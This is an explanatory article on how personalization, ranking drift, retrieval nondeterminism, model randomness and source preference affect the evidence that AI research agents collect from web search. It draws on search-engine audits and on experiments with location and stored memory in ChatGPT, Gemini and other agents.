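# Personalization and ranking bias in AI research agents that gather evidence from the web

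## How an AI research agent finds its sources

An AI research agent is a program built around a language model that answers a question by searching the web, reading some of the pages it finds and writing a report with citations. It works in several steps, so what it reads early shapes what it looks for next. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents, and "deep research" has become the usual name for them. Elicit offers a similar service for scientific literature.

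Two people who ask the same agent the same question can receive reports based on different sources. The differences may come partly from who the people are or where they live, partly from the search engine, and partly from chance. Someone who wants a quick answer may never notice, but the differences matter more in a literature review, which should give a fair account of all the research on a question. Other people cannot check a review they cannot repeat, and a review that draws on only one part of the research may reach the wrong conclusion.

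### From question to report

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automating scientific work, describes research agents as converging on the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. For example, someone might ask an agent whether melatonin helps adults with insomnia fall asleep.

The agent may not search at all, because a language model is trained on a great deal of medical text and can answer from that. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their makers' APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The standing instructions that a company gives its model explain some of the gap. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it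 searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat. A product sold for research will presumably search, but in each later round the agent must decide again whether it has enough information.

Next the agent turns the question into search queries. "Melatonin insomnia adults randomized trial" and "does melatonin work for sleep" are both reasonable, but they will probably return different kinds of pages. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations, including queries and results, donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. Nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the agent drops much of what the user wrote. It also draws on the earlier conversation, to which about 80% of the terms in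 first-round queries traced back. About 30% traced back to the latest prompt, so some terms must count under both.

Personalization can affect which sources an agent finds. It is any difference in queries or results that arises from the user's location, account, history, stored memory or stated profile. For example, if a user mentioned a night-shift job ten messages ago, the agent may search for studies of shift workers and return trials on them, even though the user didn't ask for those.

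Queries also vary because of the language model itself. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw strays from the most likely token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, but commercial model services still give varying answers, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the main reason. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they calculate, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is most likely. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was. Model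 randomness is all the variation, from the draw or from the server, that would remain if the search results stayed the same.

The agent then sends the queries to a search engine, normally through a search API, a service that returns results to a program instead of to a person's browser. The engine looks up each query in an index it has already prepared. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers download pages from the web. Next, the engine analyzes those pages and stores information about them in the index, a very large database. When a query arrives, the engine picks matching pages from the index and ranks them using hundreds of factors. Some pages never reach the index, because a site's owner can bar the crawler, a login screen can stop it, and Google does not promise to index everything it processes. If a melatonin trial is missing from an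 engine's index, no query to that engine will find it.

Google's ranking depends on the searcher's location, language and device, and can also depend on search history for signed-in users who have personalization switched on. But Google tells users that time may be one of the biggest reasons their results differ from someone else's, since new pages keep entering the index and the ranking method keeps changing. Ranking drift is this change over time in the results for the same query. By its own count, Google launched 4,781 changes to its search engine in 2023, or about 13 a day.

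Two identical searches made at the same moment can also return different results, which is called retrieval nondeterminism. Google describes two mechanisms that can cause this. A ranking change takes time to reach all of its data centers, so one search may use the new method while another still uses the old one. Google also runs live experiments, 16,871 of them in 2023, which it shows to a small proportion of randomly selected people. This account covers Google's public search page. The same mechanisms probably operate in the engines behind chatbots, but those engines differ between platforms, and the rates could be quite different.

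Search engines have fewer ways to personalize results for an agent than for a person using a browser. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Web search*, and Anthropic's, *Web search tool*, both list a setting for the user's approximate location, by country, region, city or time zone, but neither lists one for the user's past searches. If an agent's results are personalized, the most likely reasons are therefore the location and the wording of the query.

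Search tools return a short list of results. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received an average of 14 results per query, Claude and Grok about nine each, and DeepSeek five. Each result has an address, a title and a text extract, or snippet, which is often all that an agent sees of the page. Developers can adjust how much text the model receives. OpenAI offers low, medium and high settings, and newer versions of Anthropic's tool let the model write code that filters the results before it reads them. A filter that looks for the word "insomnia" might discard a trial whose abstract uses only the term "sleep onset latency".

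The agent then picks a few pages to open. OpenAI's tool has separate actions for running a search, opening a page and finding a passage within a page. Ranking bias can enter at this point if the order of results systematically affects which pages the agent picks, regardless of the quality of their evidence. For example, an agent may always open the top three results.

An agent's sources can also reflect source preference, a tendency of the search engine or the model to choose or cite some publishers or websites over others when the content is equally good. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received and were absent from Claude's. They also found that the pages agents cited came from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. Neither finding establishes a source preference, because popular sites may have better pages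 and users of different chatbots ask different things. To establish one, a researcher has to compare sources while holding the content equal.

After reading, the agent condenses the pages into notes and revises its picture of the evidence. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, put the whole process into a formal model. They imagine a list of every finding that could bear on the question, with a 1 beside each finding that the evidence so far supports and a 0 beside the rest. At the start every entry is 0. Each round then consists of four random draws:

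1. The agent draws a query, or the decision to stop, with probabilities that depend on the question and the current list.
2. The search engine returns material in response to the query.
3. The agent draws a summary of that material.
4. The agent draws an updated list, given the summary.

The search engine is the only source of variation outside the agent, so a researcher can study the agent's own variation separately by saving the engine's results and replaying them. In this model, small differences grow because each round starts from the list left by the previous round. If the first summary of a melatonin trial leaves out the dose, the agent may never search for evidence on dose. Zhai and colleagues tested this by making single steps of an agent more random, and found that the final reports varied more when the added randomness came early than when it came late.

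The loop ends when the agent judges that it has enough evidence or when it reaches a limit. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of searches, and says a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison ten or more. By default, OpenAI limits how much text its search tool can return in one run. A cap of five searches might end the melatonin review before the agent has looked for side effects.

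Finally, the agent writes its report, citing only some of the sources it found. In the donated conversations, DeepSeek cited 34.1% of its search results, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%. Amani and colleagues also compared the claims in the answers with the text of the pages. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the platform and setting, were supported by a search result that the answer never cited. The reference list is thus a poor record of the search, and two reports with the same references may draw on different pages.

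### Telling the causes apart

When two reports on melatonin disagree, the reports themselves seldom reveal why. Each possible cause calls for its own comparison.

| Cause | What differs | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Queries or results, because of who the user is | Two users send the same question at the same moment |
| Ranking drift | Results for a query, because the index or the ranking has changed | One user repeats a query after several weeks |
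| Retrieval nondeterminism | Results for a query, though the conditions and the time are the same | One user sends a query twice at once |
| Model randomness | Queries, notes or conclusions, though the search results are the same | A researcher feeds the same saved results to the model several times |
| Source preference | The publishers that the engine returns or the agent picks, though the content is equally good | A researcher shows the same text under different publishers' names |

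In practice, these comparisons mix different causes of variation. Two users who search at the same moment will see some differences through retrieval nondeterminism alone, so a study of personalization needs to measure the difference between two identical requests and count only differences beyond that noise baseline. For comparisons over time, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name. A researcher who runs the melatonin question in March and again in September may therefore mistake a change of model for ranking drift.

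Source preference also differs from the other entries in the table because it can be constant. A constant preference adds no variation between runs of one service, but it biases every report in the same direction.

### Reproducibility and neutrality

A search can be biased in the same direction every time it is run, so reproducibility and neutrality are separate properties. Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating a search or review gives the same sources and conclusion. Neutrality is the absence of systematic bias in the evidence gathered, measured against a stated reference. A natural reference is the evidence pool, meaning all the relevant documents a search could have found, whether or not the agent read them.

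Jaradeh and Auer argue in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI* that agents systematically over-sample open-access papers because they have no legal right to bypass subscription barriers. This can make a review badly one-sided even if it is completely reproducible. As a hypothetical example, suppose 24 of 40 melatonin trials found a benefit, but only ten of the 40 are free to read, and nine of those ten found a benefit. An agent that cannot get past paywalls would read the same ten trials on every run and report each time that 90% of trials support the drug, when the true figure is 60%.

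Now suppose another agent has access to every trial but has time to read only ten, which it picks at random. Two of its runs will share two or three trials on average, so their reference lists will hardly ever match. Over many runs, though, six in ten of the trials it reads will show a benefit, the same proportion as in the pool. Its selection is unbiased but hard to reproduce. In about 13% of runs, most of the trials it reads would still show no benefit, and someone who read only that report couldn't tell that most trials in the pool do show one.

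Everyday search results don't need to be the same for everyone or from day to day. Someone looking for pizza wants results for their city, and it matters little if the list changes tomorrow. A literature review has to meet a stricter standard because other people rely on its conclusion without redoing the work. It has to report the databases, queries and dates of its search and the rules for keeping or dropping a study, and reporting standards such as PRISMA spell out the details. Readers can then repeat the search, or at least see what it would have missed.

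Jaradeh and Auer propose that agents produce an audit trail linking each statement to the exact query, a permanent identifier such as a DOI, and the reasoning step that justified including the source. They have not tested the proposal on a working system. Current tools supply some of this information. OpenAI's tool usually returns the queries, and developers can request the complete list of pages consulted. Anthropic's returns the query and each result's title and address, but it encrypts the text of the results, so an outsider cannot check from the log exactly what text the model received.

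### Measuring how far two lists agree

Studies of reproducibility usually use Jaccard overlap to measure how similar two sets of sources are. It is the number of items the sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, or J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose two searches on melatonin return ten results each, and five results appear in both lists. The lists contain 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 distinct results, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list matches. With eight shared results, the overlap would be 8/12, or 0.67.

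The overlap between two engines' results also depends on how many results each returns. If one returns five and the other fourteen, roughly the averages for DeepSeek and ChatGPT, the overlap cannot exceed 5/14, or 0.36, even when the longer list contains every item in the shorter one. A low score may therefore reflect how many results the services return more than which ones they favour.

The items need not be web pages. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies the measure to the wording of repeated answers and reports averages of 0.89 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.97 for llama3.1-8b, two small older models, at temperature zero. In a literature review, the choice of item can change the result a lot. A trial may have one address at its journal and another in a medical database, so a count by address would treat it as two sources and a count by study would treat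 it as one.

Jaccard overlap does not depend on order. Two lists with the same ten results in opposite orders score 1, yet an agent that opens only the top three would read entirely different pages. Rank-biased overlap, one measure that accounts for order, calculates the share of results the lists have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, then averages those shares with weights that shrink further down. The two reversed lists share nothing until the sixth place, where two of the top six match. A plain average over the ten depths is 0.35, and giving more weight to the top lowers the score further.

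## Audits of search engines

Long before AI agents searched the web, researchers were measuring how much search results depend on who is searching. They used audits, in which outsiders send chosen queries to a system they cannot inspect and infer from the results what affects its output. Many of these audits tested the idea of the "filter bubble", a term from the writer Eli Pariser, who feared that search engines would show people only what an algorithm predicted they wanted. His best-known example came from the Egyptian revolution, when some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got travel agencies.

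An example like this doesn't show how often results differ, or why. The people may have searched from different countries or hours apart, or Google may have included one of them in a live experiment.

### How an audit isolates personalization

Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, a paper from 2013, developed a method that later audits built on. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Google gives men and women different results for "melatonin insomnia". The method has five steps:

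1. Create accounts that are identical except for one attribute, here gender, and then create a duplicate of one of them, such as a second female account.
2. Send the query from every account at the same moment, so that the index doesn't change between one search and the next.
3. Send all the requests from neighbouring network addresses to the same Google data center, so that every account appears to be in the same place and gets its results from the same copy of the index.
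4. Wait 11 minutes before the next query.
5. Compare the male account's results with a female account's, and subtract the difference between the two female accounts.

The researchers waited between searches because Google let one search influence the next. When they searched for "test" and then "touring", Google included pages about Turing tests, and only about seven of the ten results matched those for "touring" on its own. The effect disappeared after ten minutes.

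The difference in results between two identical female accounts is the noise baseline. If 4% of results differ between them and 6% differ between the male and female accounts, only two percentage points can come from gender. A researcher without the duplicate account would attribute all 6% to gender. The baseline also has to come from the same queries as the test, because some queries give much less stable results than others.

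An audit can detect personalization but cannot rule it out, because the engine may respond to an attribute the researchers didn't vary or to a longer user history than the one they built.

### Personalization on Google and Bing

Hannak and colleagues measured how much Google personalized real people's search results. They paid 200 Google users in the United States $2 each to send their searches through a proxy, a server that relays and records web traffic. A web page ran the same 80 searches in each person's browser, and for every search the proxy sent the same query at the same moment from two accounts with almost no history. After subtracting the difference between those two accounts, the researchers attributed differences in 11.7% of results to personalization. They considered this a lower bound because the proxy worked only with Google's unencrypted site, where Google had switched off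 some personalization.

In an extended version of the paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) reported a figure of 15.8% from the same test on 100 Bing users. They found no noticeable personalization on DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users. They collected all of this data in 2012 and 2013.

Personalization varied widely around these averages, depending on the query. On Google, the most personalized queries included store chains such as Gap and Home Depot, along with "greece" and "human rights". The least personalized included "what is gout", "what is lupus" and "psoriatic arthritis", which are much closer to the subject of a medical review. Bing's most personalized queries included "abortion" and "tax cuts".

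Comparing results from recruited users can show how much the results differ, but not which attribute causes the difference, because real people differ in many ways at once. Hannak and colleagues therefore created their own accounts and had each one run 120 queries a day for a week. The browser, the operating system, and the age and gender on the account made no measurable difference to the results. Logging in changed the order of the results but not which results appeared.

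Location clearly affected the results. Searches from different US states had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.91, which corresponds to one different result on about half of ten-result pages. But the results changed about as much from one day to the next, with an average overlap of 0.9.

Search history had no measurable effect on the results. The researchers had some accounts search for websites popular with a particular group, such as people on high incomes, and had others click on results or browse those websites. The extended study ran its accounts for 30 days and found the same for Google and Bing. These histories were artificial, though, and much shorter than those of someone who has used the same account for years.

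Personalization was weakest at the top of the page. In the scripted tests that varied login or location, the first result changed in about 5% of comparisons and the seventh in 33%. An agent that opened only the top few results would have missed many of these differences.

### Location

*Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) examined the effect of location in more detail. Google's mobile site gets GPS coordinates from the browser, so the researchers supplied false ones to make a group of machines in one place search as if from anywhere. To check that this worked, they sent the same coordinates from 50 machines across the United States, and 94% of the results were identical.

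One audit used 59 locations, which were the centers of 22 states, 22 Ohio counties, and 15 voting districts in a single Ohio county. It sent each query twice at the same moment from every location to measure noise in the results. The 240 queries consisted of 33 local terms, such as "bank" and "KFC", 120 politicians' names, and 87 controversial topics, such as "stem cell research", "fluoridate water" and "autism caused by vaccines".

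For the local terms, 18% to 34% of results depended on location after the researchers subtracted noise, and the share grew with distance. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise that the researchers could not confidently attribute them to location. Among the controversial terms, broad ones such as "health" and "politics" were the most personalized. This suggests that a specific query like "melatonin insomnia randomized trial" would depend less on location than "sleep", although none of these studies tested that comparison.

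Two simultaneous searches for the same local term from the same place often returned substantially different results. About a quarter of this noise came from maps, usually because Google put a map on one page and not on the other. Without the paired queries, the researchers would have counted all of the noise as an effect of location.

### Political queries

People worry most about filter bubbles in politics. For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) recruited 187 people to install a browser extension in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. The extension ran each search in an ordinary window and an incognito window at the same time. The incognito window did not send the user's existing cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a browser. The searches started from 21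 terms, such as "Donald Trump", "Republican" and "Russia", and added Google's suggestions for each, which produced 15,337 pairs of pages.

The researchers scored each pair with rank-biased overlap and described personalization as relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google than for those who were not, and 37.6% higher on the day after the inauguration than four weeks later. People who belonged to different parties got about the same amount of personalization, though they did not necessarily see the same pages.

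This design cannot detect the effect of location because both windows search from the same computer. It also had one incognito window per person instead of two, so the scores include noise as well as personalization. The noise probably affected everyone about equally, so it is unlikely to explain why logged-in users had higher scores, but it makes the overall level of personalization look higher than it was.

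Google's own statements agree with much of this. According to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*, the company said it used only the searcher's location and the immediate context of a previous search to personalize results. Google has an interest in saying so, as DuckDuckGo did in publishing a 2018 study that accused Google of perpetuating filter bubbles. A Search Engine Land reporter compared results in private and ordinary windows for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" and found minor differences.

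The early audits found little evidence that personalization is large. Most results were the same for everyone, much of the variation came from location, and results for factual queries varied least. In a literature review, the reviewer's identity was therefore probably a minor cause of differences in Google results during the 2010s. The results still weren't repeatable, because they changed from day to day for everyone.

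### Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in 2024

Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, reached a different conclusion. They audited Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the spring of 2024, using 27 queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict, such as "Gaza tunnels", and 27 on general subjects, such as "how to tie a tie". Their automated browsers, or bots, appeared to be in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York. They added features in stages:

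- One group of bots differed only in location.
- Another also had its browser set to the main language of the country.
- A third also had a browsing history, which it built by visiting 20 local news pages, either about the conflict or about subjects such as films and health. This group ran only ten queries of each kind.

The researchers measured the difference between two pages as 1 minus their rank-biased overlap, so identical pages score 0. They weighted the top of the page very heavily. Two pages that differed only in the order of their first two results would score 0.30, but only about 0.06 with the less top-heavy weighting that Robertson and colleagues used. The scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

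When only location varied, results tended to differ more between bots in different countries than between bots in the same country. After correction for multiple comparisons, this effect was statistically significant only on DuckDuckGo. When browser language varied too, it was also significant on Google. On Yahoo, no difference between countries was significant in any of the three stages.

The result for browsing history most directly contradicts the earlier audits. For conflict queries on Google, two bots without a history differed by 0.12 on average. Bots with a history differed from those without one by 0.22 to 0.24, even though none had a Google account. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo showed no significant effect of history.

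This is evidence that browsing history can change what Google returns, but it is less clear that Google was matching results to the user's interests. Histories of conflict news and ordinary news changed the results by almost the same amount (0.24 and 0.22). Google may instead treat any browser with cookies differently from a new one. The baseline is also limited, because only two of the eight bots in each country had no history.

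Damião and colleagues also concluded that search engines customize results more for conflict queries than for general ones. Their averages are consistent with this, but only one of their 18 comparisons between the two kinds of query was significant after correction. That one compared bots with identical settings, so it measured noise rather than customization.

The researchers then asked crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the news articles favored one side. The balance varied by location, and the top three results on Google and DuckDuckGo tended to be more pro-Israel than the full set. But GPT-4o rated many more articles neutral than the crowd workers did, so the measured size of any bias depends on who rates the articles.

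### Larger audits and AI-driven accounts

*Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes 15 rounds of data collection on up to eight search engines, with as many as 720 automated browsers in a round. The browsers ran in sync, each entering a query, scrolling through the results and deleting its cookies every seven minutes. This procedure was meant to imitate an anonymous user, so that any remaining differences in the results would come from the engine, the location or chance.

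In one series of search engine audits run with automated browsers, researchers usually collected more than 80% of the results they expected, but the gaps were uneven. In one round in October 2020, 99% of the Firefox browsers retrieved Google's text results, compared with 30% of the Chrome browsers. The researchers noticed that Google detected their Chrome bots more often. The Russian engine Yandex blocked addresses that sent too many queries. Missing data like this can bias an audit if the blocked browsers would have received different results from the others. An engine may also recognize a bot without blocking it and give it results that a person wouldn't see.

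Scripted accounts also behave less like people than auditors would like, because they follow fixed rules even when researchers give them a history. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) proposed having a language model control each account instead. The model receives a description of a person, including their demographics and political views, and decides how that person would react to each item the account is shown.

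The purpose is to separate who the user appears to be from how the user behaves. A 55-year-old may see different content from a 25-year-old because the platform responds to age, or because the two click on different things. Morosini and colleagues define the effect they want to measure as

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the way the account behaves, S is the attribute the platform can see, such as an age of 55 (s₁) or 25 (s₀), Y is an outcome, such as the share of political content, and E is the average over many accounts. Since π is the same in both terms, the difference reflects the platform's response to the attribute, including any later effects of the account reacting to what it sees. Comparing real 55-year-olds with real 25-year-olds would change both S and π.

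The researchers tested the method on the social network X, not a search engine. They ran 1,120 accounts with 14 personas for 24 days after the 2024 US election, and changed the age, gender or location on some accounts. Averaged over all personas, these changes had almost no effect. Within individual personas, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance alone would produce, so roughly half of them could be false positives. The rest suggest that an attribute can matter for some kinds of user but not others, which an audit reporting only averages would miss.

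The three designs are useful for different questions:

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited users, as in Robertson and colleagues | How much results differ for real people with real histories | Which attribute causes a difference |
| Scripted accounts, as in Kliman-Silver and colleagues | The effect of one attribute when everything else is the same | The effect of a long, realistic history |
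| AI-driven accounts, as in Morosini and colleagues | The effect of one attribute on accounts that act like a particular kind of person | Whether real people of that kind would behave the same way |

Audits that recruit users are also harder to check. Robertson and colleagues do not release their participants' raw result pages, to protect privacy, while researchers who use their own accounts can publish everything.

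### Google Scholar and bibliographic databases

Literature reviews rely mainly on bibliographic databases such as PubMed, which work differently from web search engines. A reviewer can enter a Boolean query, which combines terms with AND, OR and NOT, and the database returns every record that matches. The ranking affects the order of the records but not which ones are returned. Two people who enter the same query in PubMed at the same time should therefore get the same records.

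Google Scholar accepts some Boolean terms but ranks papers by a method that Google does not fully disclose, and it shows at most 1,000 results for a query. If more papers match, the ranking determines which ones a reviewer can see. A change in the ranking can remove a trial from a review of melatonin studies, even though the trial is still in the index.

Gusenbauer and Haddaway tested 28 academic search systems in 2020 for precision, completeness and reproducibility. They recommended only about half for systematic reviews without substantial caveats, and they judged Google Scholar unsuitable as the principal search system. Review methodologists usually use it as a supplement, for example to find reports and theses that databases leave out, or later papers that cite a known study.

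Database searches are not always repeatable either. PubMed adds new records every day and attaches subject terms to some of them later, so a query based on those terms can return older papers that it missed before. Web of Science results also depend on which collections and years the searcher's university has paid for, much as personalized results can depend on the searcher's location. Reviewers who use Web of Science therefore need to record the collections they searched as well as the query and the date.

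### From result pages to search APIs

Nearly all the web audits above measured pages designed for people. Hannak and colleagues avoided Google's search API because earlier research had shown that APIs sometimes return different results from the ordinary results page. Ulloa and colleagues also warn of this difference. An AI agent usually depends on an API, so the 11.7% figure for Google does not estimate how much an agent's sources vary between users.

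An agent's requests normally carry no Google login and none of the user's cookies, so the influences Robertson and colleagues measured should matter little. An agent also avoids the suggestions that search engines offer people as they type. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) looked for bias in more than 21,000 such suggestions for the names of German politicians.

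Location could still matter, though less predictably. When Hannak and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data center in Virginia, Google gave nine of them results for the United Kingdom, probably because a database had the wrong location for their IP addresses. An agent also searches from a company's servers, so if its search tool doesn't pass on the user's location, the engine may infer a location from the server's IP address. A user in Boston could then receive results meant for London without either the user or the agent detecting the error.

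Carry-over between searches could also affect agents' results. An agent may send several queries within a minute, well inside the ten-minute period in which Google once linked searches. If a search API linked them in the same way, the agent's early queries would influence its later results. None of these studies tested this, and an API that treats every request separately would not have the problem.

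The same method would work on a search API by varying the location setting. Researchers have begun to audit how location affects chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, where the language model's randomness adds to the noise baseline.

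## Experiments on the user's location, memory and profile

The early search engine audits found little personalization beyond location. A research agent can personalize more, because its language model may have access to saved notes about the user, earlier conversations or a written profile. The model can include these details in its queries, the search engine can adjust its results to the user's location, and the model can pick sources that suit the user. A log of the agent's queries shows only the details included in them, so detecting the other effects requires a controlled experiment.

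### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use saved memories, which are notes about the user from earlier conversations, when it writes search queries. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". ChatGPT also estimates the user's general location from their IP address and may pass that location to outside search providers, but not the IP address or any account information. A VPN can therefore change the location that ChatGPT infers, because it routes the user's traffic through a server somewhere else.

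Users may not know what an assistant has stored about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories in chat histories that ChatGPT users had donated. ChatGPT saved 96% of them without an explicit request, judging by a search of the preceding messages for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". The search may have missed some requests, but probably too few to change the overall finding. About a third of the 80 participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy is not to store it unless the user asks. If a user once told ChatGPT about their own insomnia, that memory could affect a later search on melatonin.

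Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes a feature that lets paying subscribers connect their Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Someone shopping for a coat might then get suggestions based on the brands they usually buy and a flight confirmation for Chicago in March. Google warns that the system may connect unrelated topics, and users can disconnect the apps at any time. Neither company's document gives figures for how often personal details change the sources in an answer.

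### Location in ChatGPT and Gemini

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, measured how much a user's location changes the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. They wrote 300 English questions on ten commercial topics, including insurance, cars and health care, none of which named a place. A hundred asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a hundred had answers that depend on location ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and a hundred had nothing to do with location ("best robot vacuum").

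The researchers varied the location declared in the request separately from the location of the network it came from:

- **Declared location.** They sent every question to ChatGPT from a single network, declaring in turn each of 15 US cities, London, Toronto, Sydney, Dublin and no location at all. They did this once with the question as written and once with an instruction to search the web, which gave 24,000 answers.
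- **Network location.** They sent every question to ChatGPT and Gemini without a declared location, from their own connection in Canada and through VPN servers in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They repeated the Canadian session three days later to measure drift. This gave another 7,200 answers.

They sent every request twice to provide a noise baseline. From these pairs they calculated a localization index for each question:

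localization index = J(same place) − J(different places)

Here J is the average Jaccard overlap between the websites that two answers cite. For example, if two identical requests from Boise had an overlap of 0.40, and requests from Boise and London had an overlap of 0.12, the index would be 0.28. An index of 0 means location changes the sources no more than chance does. The index cannot exceed the overlap between identical requests, so 0.23 can be a large effect for a service whose answers vary a lot between identical requests.

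| Comparison | Something nearby | Answer depends on place | Unrelated to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, two declared US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared cities in different countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, networks in different countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, networks in different countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT followed the declared location and was unaffected by the network's location. Gemini's sources changed with the country of the network but not between New York and Los Angeles, and declared coordinates had no effect on it in a pilot test.

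The researchers used the companies' APIs, so the result for ChatGPT probably doesn't hold for people who use the app. OpenAI's help page says the app estimates a user's location from their IP address. The app may pass this estimate to the model as a declared location, while in the API the developer controls that setting.

ChatGPT's queries named the place for every question about something nearby, for 48% of those whose answers depend on place, and for none of the rest. Chen and Koudas looked at pairs of answers whose queries named no place to find out whether the search engine also localized results. The index was still 0.17, compared with 0.37 when both queries named their places. For example, a user in Boise who asked when to plant tomatoes got a source from Oregon State University. The researchers attribute this to the search engine, but the model also had the user's location and may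 have picked local sources from a list that was the same for everyone. The researchers cannot rule this out because they recorded only the sources each answer cited, not everything the search returned.

The most important result for literature reviews is Gemini's index of 0.23 for questions unrelated to place. Drift explains little of it, because the index was only 0.05 when the same Canadian connection was compared with itself three days apart. The wording of the queries probably doesn't explain it either, since the queries named the country for only 4% of these questions. Google's search engine probably returned different results in each country.

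When no location is set, ChatGPT in effect searches as if the user were in the United States. Its sources without a location overlapped much more with those for US cities (0.25) than with those for cities in other countries (0.10). A researcher in Dublin who uses the API without setting a location may therefore get American sources without realizing it.

Whether melatonin helps people fall asleep is unrelated to place, so these results suggest that a declared location would hardly matter in ChatGPT, while the country of the network could matter a lot in Gemini. The size of the effect may not carry over from robot vacuums, because each country has its own shops and product reviews for them, whereas the main melatonin trials appear in international journals. Medical advice varies more by country. Melatonin is a prescription medicine in the United Kingdom and a dietary supplement in the United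 States, so an agent asked about its safety could find different official guidance in each.

The localization index also compares websites rather than documents. Two answers that cited completely different trials on PubMed would count as identical, so the index could miss the differences that matter most in a review.

The main experiments used small models, gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and larger models may localize more than the main results suggest. The researchers repeated part of the ChatGPT experiment with the full-size gpt-5.4, using 60 questions and six locations. On the 20 questions unrelated to place, the index was 0.11 for gpt-5.4 and 0.07 for gpt-5.4-mini. Both are higher than the 0.00 to 0.03 from the full set, and 20 questions is a small sample.

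### Memory when the search results are fixed

To test how a memory affects the model's choice of sources, a researcher has to hold the search results constant. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, did this with TRACE, an open-source program for changing one component of an agent at a time. The agents answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, their search tool returned the same ten articles whatever query they wrote, and they could open any of them. Three articles came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers and three from right-leaning publishers, and one promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory.

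Just before each question, the agent received either no memory or one short memory in a message hidden from the user. The nine memories were:

- The user identifies as a Republican, or as a Democrat.
- The user likes to read a named publisher, which was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- The user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election.
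- The user works as a college professor, or as a real estate broker. These are among the most Democratic and most Republican occupations.
- The user keeps a houseplant on their desk. This served as a placebo.

Hagar ran every combination ten times on six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5), for 3,000 runs in total. The order of the articles varied between repetitions, but each run with a memory had a matching run without one, with the articles in the same order.

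A remembered preference for a publisher had the largest effect. It raised the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. For example, GPT-6 Luna cited the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8% of answers without the memory and 58% with it.

The effect of a remembered publisher preference depended on how many sources a model cited. The Claude models typically cited six or seven of the ten articles even without a memory, so the preference mostly moved the publisher up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so the preference more often determined whether the publisher appeared at all. Personalization can therefore exclude more evidence when an agent cites few sources.

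Hagar scored the political balance of each answer's first three citations as the number from right-leaning publishers minus the number from left-leaning ones, divided by the number of citations. The Republican memory moved this score 0.125 to the right, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The Democratic memory moved it 0.035 to the left, which was not statistically significant. All six models leaned left without any memory, so they may have had less room to move further left. The occupations had no significant effect.

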